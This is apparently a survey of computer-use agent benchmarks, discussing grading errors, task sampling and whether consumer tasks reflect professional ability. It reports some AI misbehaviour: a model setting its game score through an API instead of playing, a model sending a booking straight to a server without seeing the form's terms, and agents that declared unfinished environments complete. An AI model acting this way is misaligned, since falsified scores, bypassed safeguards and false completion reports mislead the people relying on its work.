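- Compare a judge model's verdicts with people's before relying on it.
- Accept every valid end state, and check that the agent changed nothing else.
- Freeze the environment at release, and write a script that proves each task is possible.
- Publish margins of error and the scores of simple baselines.

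When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points.

### Repairs in WebArena Verified

In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They kept the original sites, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected graders that didn't match their tasks, and replaced the phrase checks with comparisons that depend on the type of data.

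In one task, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. It now returns a structured answer that gives the type of task, whether it succeeded and the data it found. If it writes "Jan" and 12, the grader converts these to "january" and 12.0 before comparing them with the reference. The grader uses no judge model, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. Agents can also choose from several error codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied", while the original benchmark had only "N/A".

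The new format catches some false passes. Suppose an agent has to report a figure but only opens the page that contains it. According to the documentation for the released version of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the original grader could pass this run because it checked only the page. The new grader fails it because the agent returned no data.

For tasks that involve opening a page or changing a site, the grader reads a log of the browser's requests to the server. The grader therefore doesn't depend on page layout, and researchers can regrade an old run without restarting the sites.

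The repairs reduced false failures by about 11% on the one agent that El hattami and colleagues tested. They also selected a harder subset of 137 tasks, which costs 83% less to run. ServiceNow's documentation now lists 258 tasks in this subset, so a score on "WebArena Verified Hard" needs a version number to be comparable.

### A review of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues published a broader audit in July 2026. They collected 150 runs that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks. Of these, 57 were OSWorld runs from three agents. The other 93 came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agents' runs, and included some on AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the open web.

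GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. They labelled each failure as genuine, a grading error, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label both models had chosen.

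| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 10% to 29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 10% to 42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 5% to 32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 0% to 14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 10% to 42% |
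| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10% to 22% |

(The intervals use the Wilson method. The paper gives the one for the total.)

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected its answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena had no detected errors, perhaps because its graders compare specific fields in a database with values fixed in advance. But with only 24 runs, its true error rate could be as high as 14%.

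The audit is good evidence that a substantial share of recorded failures are wrong, but the exact share depends on who is judging. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one annotator judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another judged 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, one model found 8 grading errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

Among the 122 genuine failures, the most common problem was repeating an action that had no effect (29.5%). One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing that there were no results. Errors in carrying out a sound plan, including misplaced clicks, caused only 13.9%. The 2024 OSWorld paper found inaccurate clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures it examined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest decisive mistake in each run.

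A later audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate of grading errors. The team reviewed 468 failed runs by GPT-5.5, which was tested in four set-ups on the benchmark's 165 tasks. They overturned 47 of the failures (10%), which raised the four scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Grading errors also made extra steps look more harmful than they were. The set-up that allowed 15 steps initially had 49 passes, and the one that allowed 25 had 43. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

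### How wrong verdicts change a score

Both audits reviewed only runs that the graders had marked as failures, so they could not detect false passes. Their corrections can therefore only raise a score.

The effect of false failures is easy to calculate. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 8 of the 57 OSWorld failures, or 14%, were correct work. If an agent scores 80%, it fails 20% of the tasks. If 14% of those failures are really passes, the corrected score is

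$$80 + 0.14 \times 20 = 82.8$$

or about 83%. Removing broken tasks from the total, at the rate found in the same sample, would raise it to 83.4%.

False passes pull the other way. With $S$ as the recorded success rate, $g$ as the share of failures that are really passes and $f$ as the share of passes that are really failures, the true rate is

$$T = S(1-f) + (1-S)g$$

An agent that scores 80% has four times as many passes as failures, so even a small error rate among the passes matters a lot. If 3.5% of the passes are false, they cancel the gain from 80% to 82.8%. OSWorld's true scores could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded ones.

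The 14% also won't apply equally to every agent, because grading errors make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct work and makes no other mistakes. An agent that completes 40% of the tasks is recorded at 38%, and about 3% of its recorded failures are grading errors. An agent that completes 85% is recorded at 80.75%, and 22% of its recorded failures are grading errors.

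### OSWorld-Pro's subgoals

In OSWorld-Pro, by Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, each of the 305 tasks has about nine subgoals, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. In one task, the agent prepares a quarterly business review by building a spreadsheet, adding totals and a chart, writing a report that refers to the figures, and making a presentation that reuses the chart.

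Claude Opus 5 scored lower here than on OSWorld, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and passing rules, despite their similar names.

| | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly forums, tutorials and the developers' own ideas | A language model, with checks by people |
| Applications per task | 1.34 | 3.45 |
| Operating system | Ubuntu with one desktop interface | 19 versions of Linux and 13 interfaces |
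| Condition for passing | The final state is correct | The agent completed every feasible subgoal at some point |
| Grader | A script for each task | GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the whole run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% |

Opus 5's 75.7% is the share of whole tasks completed, and missing one feasible subgoal fails the task. The closest thing to a partial score is the share of feasible subgoals completed, which was 85.6% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals but slightly fewer whole tasks, at 74.8%.

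A run can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. An agent that completes every subgoal and then accidentally deletes the report would pass under OSWorld-Pro's rule but fail a check of the final state. An agent that reaches the right result but skips a listed subgoal would get the opposite results. Because of this difference, and because harder tasks probably explain much of the 7.7-point gap, the gap doesn't mean that OSWorld overstated Opus 5's ability by that amount.

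MiniMax M3, an open model, was 8 points behind Opus 5 on OSWorld but 47 points behind on OSWorld-Pro. About 39% of its clicks advanced a feasible subgoal, compared with 89% for Opus 5. Wang and colleagues saw it repeatedly miss the button that closes a window. They suggest that open models do badly on unfamiliar versions of Linux because their training data comes mostly from Ubuntu.

Differences among the top models are too small to rank them. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, 2 points ahead of the newer Opus 5, but the margin of error on each score is nearly 5 points.

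The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched people's verdicts on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between human reviewers. Its verdicts on whole tasks are probably less reliable, since one misjudged subgoal can change the result. It was much worse than people at recognising impossible subgoals, but the final scores use human labels for those. The judge was also one of the models tested. It scored four other models above itself, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

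The step-by-step record also shows wasted effort. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to any subgoal. Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying impossible subgoals for an average of 40 steps, while Opus 5 gave up after about ten.

### Does a script count as computer use?

One OSWorld task that Epoch AI reviewed is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice Calc, but an agent can identify the open file and edit it with a few lines of Python. The grader accepts the result because it checks only the file.

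Agents can do this even when their harness has no code tool, by typing commands into a terminal window. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python's spreadsheet packages this way.

Counting mouse and keyboard actions doesn't show whether an agent used the intended software. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of scientific software, 86.7% of the actions analysed in one group of statistics tasks used the mouse-and-keyboard library, largely because typing in a terminal window counts as using the interface. In one of these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 used the language R from a terminal instead of the statistics program SAS, on the grounds that R was already installed and equally acceptable. The task allowed this, but the run provides no evidence that the model can use SAS.

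The case for counting scripts is that users want the work done and usually don't mind how. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) treats the graphical interface and an API, through which programs exchange commands and data, as two ways to operate the same software. In its experiments on four competitions, the same model's scores through the two differed by no more than four points when it had the same inputs and operations, and it scored higher through the screen in two of the four.

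*CUAWright* (2026) goes further and has agents do everything through terminal commands, taking a screenshot only when they need one. Its developers argue that a screenshot reveals too little about the state of the computer, and report that the method works well for web, desktop and design tasks. Other agents combine screen actions with commands. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a nearly even mix of the two on OSWorld-Verified and its successor, OSWorld 2.0.

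Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues the opposite. The company is developing agents that operate interfaces directly, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The company describes a hotel-booking task in OSWorld 2.0 where GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address that accepts reservations and sent one there without filling in the form. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to set its score in a game through the API instead of playing.

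Steelman Labs reasonably objects that some work can be done only through the interface, and that bypassing it can have side effects the software's designers didn't plan for. For example, an agent that contacts a server directly may never see the cancellation terms shown on a booking form. The company also says that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, but gives examples rather than a count. Its claim that clicking would be faster isn't always true, because the command-line agent in *OpenComputer* took about half as long as the faster screen agent on tasks suited to both.

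Filling the spreadsheet's cells with a script produces the result the user asked for, but writing a game score into a database falsifies the score. Even someone who accepts scripts as computer use should count the falsified score as a failure.

Benchmarks differ on whether it matters how an agent completes a task. OSWorld accepts any method that produces the right state. For some tasks, WebArena Verified requires a particular request from a browser, so an agent that makes the same change through an API can fail. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which presents one such agent, needed its own grading set-up to compare it fairly with a browser agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) mainly evaluates how well agents operate the graphical interface. It contrasts this with Agents' Last Exam, where only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the primary tool.

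*Learn from Move* (2026) questions whether developers should keep making screen tasks longer if another interface makes them much easier. Making a task longer doesn't force an agent to use the screen. A benchmark meant to test screen skills has to restrict the agent's tools or state the required method in the instruction, and its grader has to check that the agent used it. Dong and colleagues likewise recommend that graders in general test exactly what the task asks for.

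The choice of method matters especially for professional software, because some programs can't be controlled by script. To compare the two kinds of agent, OpenComputer had to leave out applications that can't be operated from a terminal. An agent that passes OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks by writing Python has shown that it can edit spreadsheets, but not that it can use a program with no command interface. Zhou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by limiting each agent to one method and reporting the scores separately.

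## The argument that consumer tasks misstate professional ability

Intelligence Indeed's founder treated a 90% score on OSWorld as a sign of readiness for industry. Several research groups reject that kind of inference. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computer-use suites mostly sample short tasks in common applications.
2. Professional work draws on other skills.
3. Success on the short, common tasks therefore doesn't guarantee success in professional work.
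4. So a high score on these suites supports no claim about jobs.

### Who makes each claim

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) makes all four claims. It describes current benchmarks as short tasks, such as changing wallpapers and filling in web forms, in a narrow set of consumer apps. Epoch AI's review supports this for OSWorld, where it found a median of six actions per task. The description also fits Mind2Web and the phone suites. It fits WebArena less well, because nearly half of WebArena's tasks involve code hosting or store administration. It hardly fits WorkArena and TheAgentCompany, which the paper includes in its comparison.

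As examples of what professional work needs, some proponents of this argument cite a radiology program loaded with annotated CT scans and business software filled with past transactions. They add that real workflows often take hundreds of steps. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, point to the unclear goals of management and legal work, and to results that are hard to check because they depend on many earlier steps.

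A task can be difficult because it is long or because it requires specialist knowledge. Planning a family holiday can take hundreds of steps but requires no training, while prescribing a drug in a patient-record system may take six clicks but requires years of medical school. Longer consumer tasks would be enough to reveal the main obstacle if it is length, but if it is knowledge, benchmark developers need specialists to write the tasks.

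Aggarwal and colleagues' third claim is that an agent that can change a wallpaper and use a shopping site "may still fail entirely" at analysing satellite images in QGIS, a mapping program. That is surely possible, but much the same is true of almost any two tasks. To conclude that high scores "reveal little" about professional work, they need to show that agents' scores on the two kinds of task are only weakly related. If the agents that did best on consumer tasks nearly always did best on specialist ones, OSWorld would still be useful for choosing between them.

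### Overstating and misstating

A benchmark overstates an agent's ability when its score is higher than the agent's success rate in the job. It misstates ability when it ranks agents in the wrong order or points developers to the wrong weakness. Two invented models show the difference. If a share $w$ of the tasks is routine, and a model succeeds on a share $r$ of routine tasks and $s$ of specialist ones, its overall score is

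$$S = wr + (1-w)s$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 95% | 85% |
| Specialist tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Benchmark with 80% routine tasks | 84% | 80% |
| Job with 30% routine tasks | 56.5% | 67.5% |

The benchmark overstates A's success on the job by 27.5 points and B's by 12.5. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because A does better than B only when more than two-thirds of the tasks are routine.

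The benchmark also misleads B's developers about what to improve first. B fails 20% of the benchmark, and routine tasks account for 12 of those 20 percentage points, so the developers would probably work on routine tasks first. In the job, B fails 32.5% of the tasks, and specialist work accounts for 28 of those 32.5 points.

Anyone who knows a job's mix of consumer and specialist tasks can reweight a benchmark's scores to match it, but only if the benchmark includes both kinds of task and reports their scores separately.

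Two benchmarks from November 2026 come close to a real example. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. *GDPx*, from the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. The table shows five of the nine models that appear in both. The ShellBench figures are the share of attempts passed, averaged over several harnesses and reasoning settings.

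| Model | ShellBench | GDPx v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 10.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 12.0% |

Opus 5.5 leads on GDPx but trails GPT-6 Astra by 15 points on everyday tasks. This apparent reversal is uncertain. If each GDPx task is pass or fail, a score of 12% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is too large to rank these five models reliably. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also reports that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, mainly in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

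Across all nine shared models, the rank correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models that are better at everyday tasks tend to be better at specialist ones too. The comparison is weak evidence of skill with a graphical interface, because ShellBench's agents work through a terminal, tool calls and APIs.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agent benchmarks with the work Americans do. They sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks, adding tasks from each benchmark until new ones differed little from those already sampled.

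GPT-5 then matched each task to every relevant entry in two lists based on the O\*NET occupational database. One list has 23 job families, such as management, divided into occupations and their typical tasks. The other has 41 work activities, such as getting information. The researchers compared the number of matches with the number of workers and their total pay. People checked 90 tasks, and their agreement with GPT-5 was about 90%.

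| Job family | US workers | Total annual pay | Benchmark matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 8,622 |
| Office and administrative support | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 3,186 |
| Management | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | about 270 |

The worker and pay figures, and the first two counts of matches, come from an article about the study, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*. (The article gives 676 matches for management, but the paper gives 1.4% of 19,179, which is about 270.)

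Programming is clearly over-represented. Management gets few tasks even though the researchers estimate that 88% of it is digital work. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3% of the matches. Wang and colleagues put the computer and mathematical family at 7.6% of employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, gives 92.4% as the share for all other occupations. But the family's 5.2 million workers would be 7.6% of only about 68 million people, less than half the US workforce. The percentage may therefore count only digital work, and programmers' share of all jobs is below 7.6%.

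Wang and colleagues also measured how much of each list a benchmark covers, and the next table converts their percentages into counts. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), tests models on work from 44 occupations.

| Benchmark | Job families covered (of 23) | Work activities covered (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 6 | 9 |
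| Mind2Web | 7 | 13 |
| OSWorld | 7 | 19 |
| TheAgentCompany | 7 | 23 |
| WebArena | 9 | 18 |
| GDPval | 11 | 24 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 13 | 35 |

These counts measure variety, not professional difficulty. One matching task is enough to cover a job family, and Mind2Web's consumer tasks cover more families than WorkArena's office software tasks. The method matches each task to the job it resembles, so a consumer task such as booking a flight can count as work because administrative assistants also do it.

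Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness. A task can be relevant to a job while leaving out most of the job's context and complexity. In their sample, 27% of tasks needed only one work activity, and only 8.5% drew on more than three job families.

In their results for skills, benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by importance. These shares are not unusually small, since each of the 41 activities would account for 2.4% if all were equally important. The more important finding is that benchmarks contain very little interaction with other people, which most jobs require.

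The study found that agent benchmarks as a whole are biased mainly towards programming, which complicates the claim that consumer tasks are the main bias. But the 43 benchmarks include eight software engineering suites such as SWE-bench, so the overall figures don't describe the screen-based suites on their own. Both complaints can be true, since an agent with excellent scores in coding and shopping would still be almost untested in management and law.

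Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since developers favour tasks that are easy to state and check. WebShop's history fits this explanation.

### Everyday computer use is poorly sampled too

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing suites don't match daily computer use either. Developers usually pick a set of applications and write tasks for each, instead of starting from what people do.

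OS-MAP starts with six areas of life: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management. The researchers divided these into 45 scenarios and chose 416 tasks in 15 Ubuntu applications. Their main source was a report on mobile app use, which they adapted to the desktop by removing categories such as payments and adding office work. They also used OECD data on computer and internet use.

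OS-MAP's sample is more deliberate than a list of forum questions, but it is doubtful that phone habits reflect what people do at a desk. About 61% of its tasks are relabelled OSWorld tasks, so OS-MAP shares much of the sample it criticises.

It also sorts the tasks by how much the agent has to handle alone. The table shows July 2025 results for UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate interfaces.

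| What the agent must do | Tasks | UI-TARS-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out specified actions | 25 | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| Plan a simple task | 234 | 14.0% | 74.8% |
| Adapt to unexpected conditions | 115 | 1.0% | 65.2% |
| Coordinate a complex workflow | 42 | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| All | 416 | 11.4% | 71.9% |

The same agent would have scored about 16% instead of 11.4% if each level had the same number of tasks. The mix of tasks can therefore distort a score even when all of them are everyday tasks.

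### The dispute over weighting by GDP

One remedy for a poor sample is to choose tasks by their economic importance. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the industries that contribute most to GDP. Aggarwal and colleagues used a similar principle to choose the software for CUA-World, which includes many specialist applications.

They first estimate each occupation's GDP. As *Gym-Anything* describes, this is the number of workers times their average wage, scaled so that all occupations add up to national GDP. They then divide that value among programs:

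$$\text{GDP}_{\text{program}} = \sum_{\text{occupations}} \text{GDP}_{\text{occ}} \cdot p \cdot c \cdot q$$

Here $p$ is the share of the occupation's work that involves computers, $c$ is the share of that work done in one category of software, and $q$ is the program's share of its category. Suppose accountants contribute $100 billion, do 60% of their work on computers, do 30% of that in spreadsheets, and use Excel for 80% of their spreadsheet work. They add 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or $14.4 billion, to Excel's total.

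The programs with the highest totals are Excel, Word, Chrome, Outlook and VS Code. OSWorld already uses Chrome and VS Code, as well as free counterparts of the other three. By this measure its applications are fairly well chosen and its weakness is its tasks, so the complaint about "common applications" is much less convincing than the complaint about short, simple tasks.

Practical limits also weaken the link to GDP. Of about 16,600 programs, only about 3,400 were free, had a graphical interface and could run on the researchers' machines without special hardware. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced each of the others with the closest free alternative. The replaced programs included the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data system that they credit with $79.5 billion in GDP. They also reserved most places in their initial selection for variety across fields rather than the highest GDP.

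Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call it a "mistake" to choose benchmark tasks by share of GDP or by O\*NET occupation. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models bring a high return, so GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (26 November 2026), they apply the same objection to GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, a test that Dong and colleagues describe as having over 1,000 tasks in 55 professional subfields. Kan and colleagues add that many tasks already can't justify the price of a top model.

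The disagreement is largely about purpose. GDP is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much existing work agents could do, but a poor guide to where the strongest models will earn money, because a large industry may need only cheap models. SemiAnalysis's choice depends on a revenue forecast that could be wrong, and it would provide no information to readers interested in insurance or government.

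GDPx also shows that a professional benchmark can understate professional ability, the opposite of the error a consumer benchmark can make. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, so the low scores are partly by design. The best score rose from 12.0% at release to 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at a typical day's work in those fields.

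### Replies to the argument

**General skill may transfer.** *SoftwareGym* (October 2026) describes a model trained on 182 synthetic desktop applications, with no data from OSWorld's programs. The share of OSWorld tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. This is good evidence that practice in one set of programs helps in another, but it concerns transfer to OSWorld's common applications. In Lù and Reddy's ServiceNow experiment, which is more relevant here, training on other websites helped much more with short tasks than with long workflows.

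Programming skill may transfer in a different way. Wang and colleagues accept that agents can use software to speed up many other kinds of work, and *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering an "incubator" for them. But an agent can write good code without knowing what the code should do.

**Scripts may replace the interface.** An agent that can edit files directly may not need to learn a specialist program's hundreds of unfamiliar buttons. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, agents that used commands did better than screen agents at computer-aided design. But scripting addresses only the difficulty of operating the program. An agent that edits an account book with Python, for example, still has to know which expenses are deductible.

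**Agents don't always score lower on professional tasks.** On the September 2026 *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard from Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks. It passed 48.9% of ShellBench's everyday tasks at its highest reasoning setting. The two tests use different tools and grading rules, so the gap doesn't measure relative difficulty.

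Strict grading explains part of ShellBench's difficulty. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported it.

**Everyday help is worth measuring for its own sake.** Koc and colleagues based their tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. They cite a study in which non-work tasks made up a growing share of consumers' messages to ChatGPT, and Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse assistant. On this view, a shopping benchmark doesn't need to relate to anyone's job. The reply is sound, but it defends consumer scores only as measures of consumer help, so it doesn't rebut the argument that they misstate professional ability.

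### What would confirm or refute each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Suites mostly sample short tasks in common applications | A count by length, application and required training finds that such tasks are the majority | Specialists recognise most of the tasks as typical of their own work |
| Professional work draws on other skills | Trained specialists pass tasks that other experienced computer users fail, even after a lesson in the software | Untrained people do about as well after a short introduction, as the WorkArena++ volunteers did |
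| Success on consumer tasks doesn't guarantee success in professional work | Agents with high consumer scores fail many specialist tasks of similar length | Agents that pass the consumer tasks also pass nearly all of the specialist ones |
| A high score supports no claim about jobs | Agents with higher scores do no better in real workplaces | Scores predict how much of an agent's work employers accept without correction |

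To test the third claim, researchers would have to run the same agents in the same harness on consumer and specialist tasks of similar length. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent failed because the work was specialised or because it was long. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 44.3% of *OSWorld 2.0* in August 2026. The newer tasks take people much longer and include professional applications, so the drop could come from either change. *OSWorld 2.0* describes its breakdown of results by occupation as "diagnostic rather than comprehensive", partly because some professional workflows are harder to recreate and grade than others.

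## 2025 and 2026: tests in specialist applications

Several of the main specialist suites test agents in engineering, medical, scientific and design programs. Their results suggest that long tasks are a more consistent obstacle than unfamiliar software, though most of the designs can't fully separate the two effects. A direct test of the argument would compare consumer and specialist tasks of the same length, which none of the main suites does.

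### ScreenSpot-Pro and small controls

Professional programs fill large screens with small buttons, so one of the first specialist benchmarks tested grounding alone. For *ScreenSpot-Pro*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to capture their screens with a shortcut key during normal work. For each screenshot, the expert drew a box around one control and wrote an instruction for it. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, and covers three operating systems and programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel.

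The target covers 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test. On a 4K display, a square target of that size would be about 76 pixels wide, compared with 408 pixels for ScreenSpot. The model answers with a single point, which is correct if it falls inside the expert's box. The score is the share of correct points.

In January 2025 the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. Much of the difficulty came from the size of the images. Running OS-Atlas-7B again on a crop around its first guess raised its score to 40.2%. Having GPT-4o suggest which parts of the screen to search raised OS-Atlas-7B's score to 48.1%, even though GPT-4o could hardly locate anything itself. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* reported 52.8% for another 7-billion-parameter model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools, up from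 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each item in the test is a single click, so task length doesn't affect the scores, but the test doesn't separate difficulty with the interface from lack of knowledge about the program. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the targets with text labels and only 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues point out that many icons have specialised meanings that rarely appear on the web, so a model has to know the program to recognise them. Specialist software wasn't always harder for OS-Atlas-7B, which scored 24.4% in scientific programs, 16.8% on ordinary operating system screens and 10.3% in computer-aided design (CAD) and engineering programs.

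The best models locate controls with 92.7% accuracy, so this is no longer their main obstacle. Misses still matter, since an agent that missed 7.3% of its clicks and never corrected one would make 20 correct clicks in a row only 22% of the time. In practice, it sees the next screenshot and can try again. The test's larger limitation is that its instructions describe the control, while an agent doing real work has to decide which control it needs and when. Li and colleagues left out planning and execution because licensing restrictions on the software could have caused legal problems.

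### ProSoftArena's levels

*ProSoftArena*, released in January 2026, has agents operate commercial programs. Its 436 tasks use 13 applications on Windows 11, including SolidWorks, AutoCAD, the mapping program ArcGIS, the molecule editor ChemDraw and the statistics language R. Twelve experts wrote the tasks, which cover art, business, natural science, medicine, social science, and technology and engineering. Scripts check the final files and settings.

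| Level | Example | Tasks | Average human steps | Average human time | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: one operation | Adjust a picture's brightness in Photoshop | 252 | 5.1 | 15 seconds | 45.9% |
| L2: a full task in one program | Draw a badminton court in AutoCAD | 164 | 20.4 | 83 seconds | 24.4% |
| L3: several programs | Add up street populations in ArcGIS and analyse them in Excel | 10 | 86.9 | 8.4 minutes | 0% |
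| L4: open-ended | Design a logo for a children's dental clinic | 10 | – | – | Compared with human work |

A fifth level, for projects that last weeks or months, has no tasks yet. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best agent at L1 and L2. No agent completed an L3 task, but L3 has only ten tasks, so the Wilson interval for a score of zero extends to 28%.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 45.9% on L1, close to its 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified, where most tasks are also short. The comparison is rough because the harnesses and graders differ, but it does not suggest that professional software alone makes short tasks much harder.

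Some of the experiments isolate the effect of the interface. GPT-5 scored 28.9% on L1 from screenshots alone and 45.1% when it also received the accessibility tree, so at least 16 points of its shortfall came from trouble reading the screen. Agents did best in business, where the main program was R, which has a simple interface and accepts scripts. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 53.2% of the L2 business tasks, compared with 10.7% in art and 9.1% in social science. Statistics also takes training, so agents can do better in a hard subject with a simple interface than in an easier subject with a difficult one.

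To test whether knowledge affects performance, the researchers gave agents short notes on the molecules they had to draw in ChemDraw. All three models improved, with larger gains on L2. Knowledge therefore matters at least in chemistry, but the experiment covers only one program. The drop from L1 to L2 can't show whether knowledge matters in the other programs, because L2 tasks are by definition longer and also require more knowledge.

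On L2 tasks in VS Code, GPT-5's success rate rose from 26.7% to 73.3% when an expert could step in and correct it. The expert spent an average of 47.5 seconds per task, more than half the time people needed for a typical L2 task. When GPT-5 had to request help itself, it did so only 0.3 times per task and succeeded on 33.3% of tasks.

### How agents built CUA-World

Experts can spend weeks setting up a single specialist program with realistic data. *Gym-Anything* (April 2026) uses AI agents for most of that work. Its benchmark, CUA-World, has 12,103 tasks in 200 applications on Linux, Windows and Android.

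After estimating how much GDP each program supports, the researchers drew up a list of about 500. According to the *Gym-Anything* project page, 100 places went to the programs with the highest totals, 200 to fields such as healthcare, education and engineering, and 200 to less represented occupations and kinds of software. The researchers built as many as their computing budget allowed. Each environment went through a loop:

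1. A creation agent, running on Claude Opus, writes scripts that install the program and load realistic data.
2. It starts the program and saves screenshots and logs as evidence.
3. A separate audit agent compares the evidence with a checklist and runs the environment itself if necessary.
4. The creation agent fixes the problems and adds what it learned to notes that later agents can use.

The audit was necessary because creation agents often declared an environment finished when it contained placeholder data or had stopped at a setup screen. In one psychology program, the agent's instruction was to press the arrow keys, but the experiment responded only to the Shift keys. The auditor caught the mistake, and the new instruction was to read the keys from the screen.

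For each program, a Claude agent then wrote about five tasks and tried them in the running software. Gemini 3 Pro used these as examples to generate about 75 more, and an automatic check removed tasks with the wrong starting screen. With the examples, 88.9% of generated tasks started correctly, compared with 55.2% without them.

### An astronomy task and its grader

In one CUA-World task, the agent receives a series of telescope images of the star WASP-12. It has to measure how much the star dims when a planet passes in front of it and then calculate the planet's size. If the star loses a fraction $\delta$ of its light, the planet's radius is

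$$R_{\text{planet}} = R_{\text{star}}\sqrt{\delta}$$

The instruction gives the star's radius as 1.599 times the Sun's. With a dip of 1.4%, the planet's radius is 0.189 times the Sun's, or about 1.84 times Jupiter's. The grader's stored answer is about 1.79, so the judge has to allow for a small difference.

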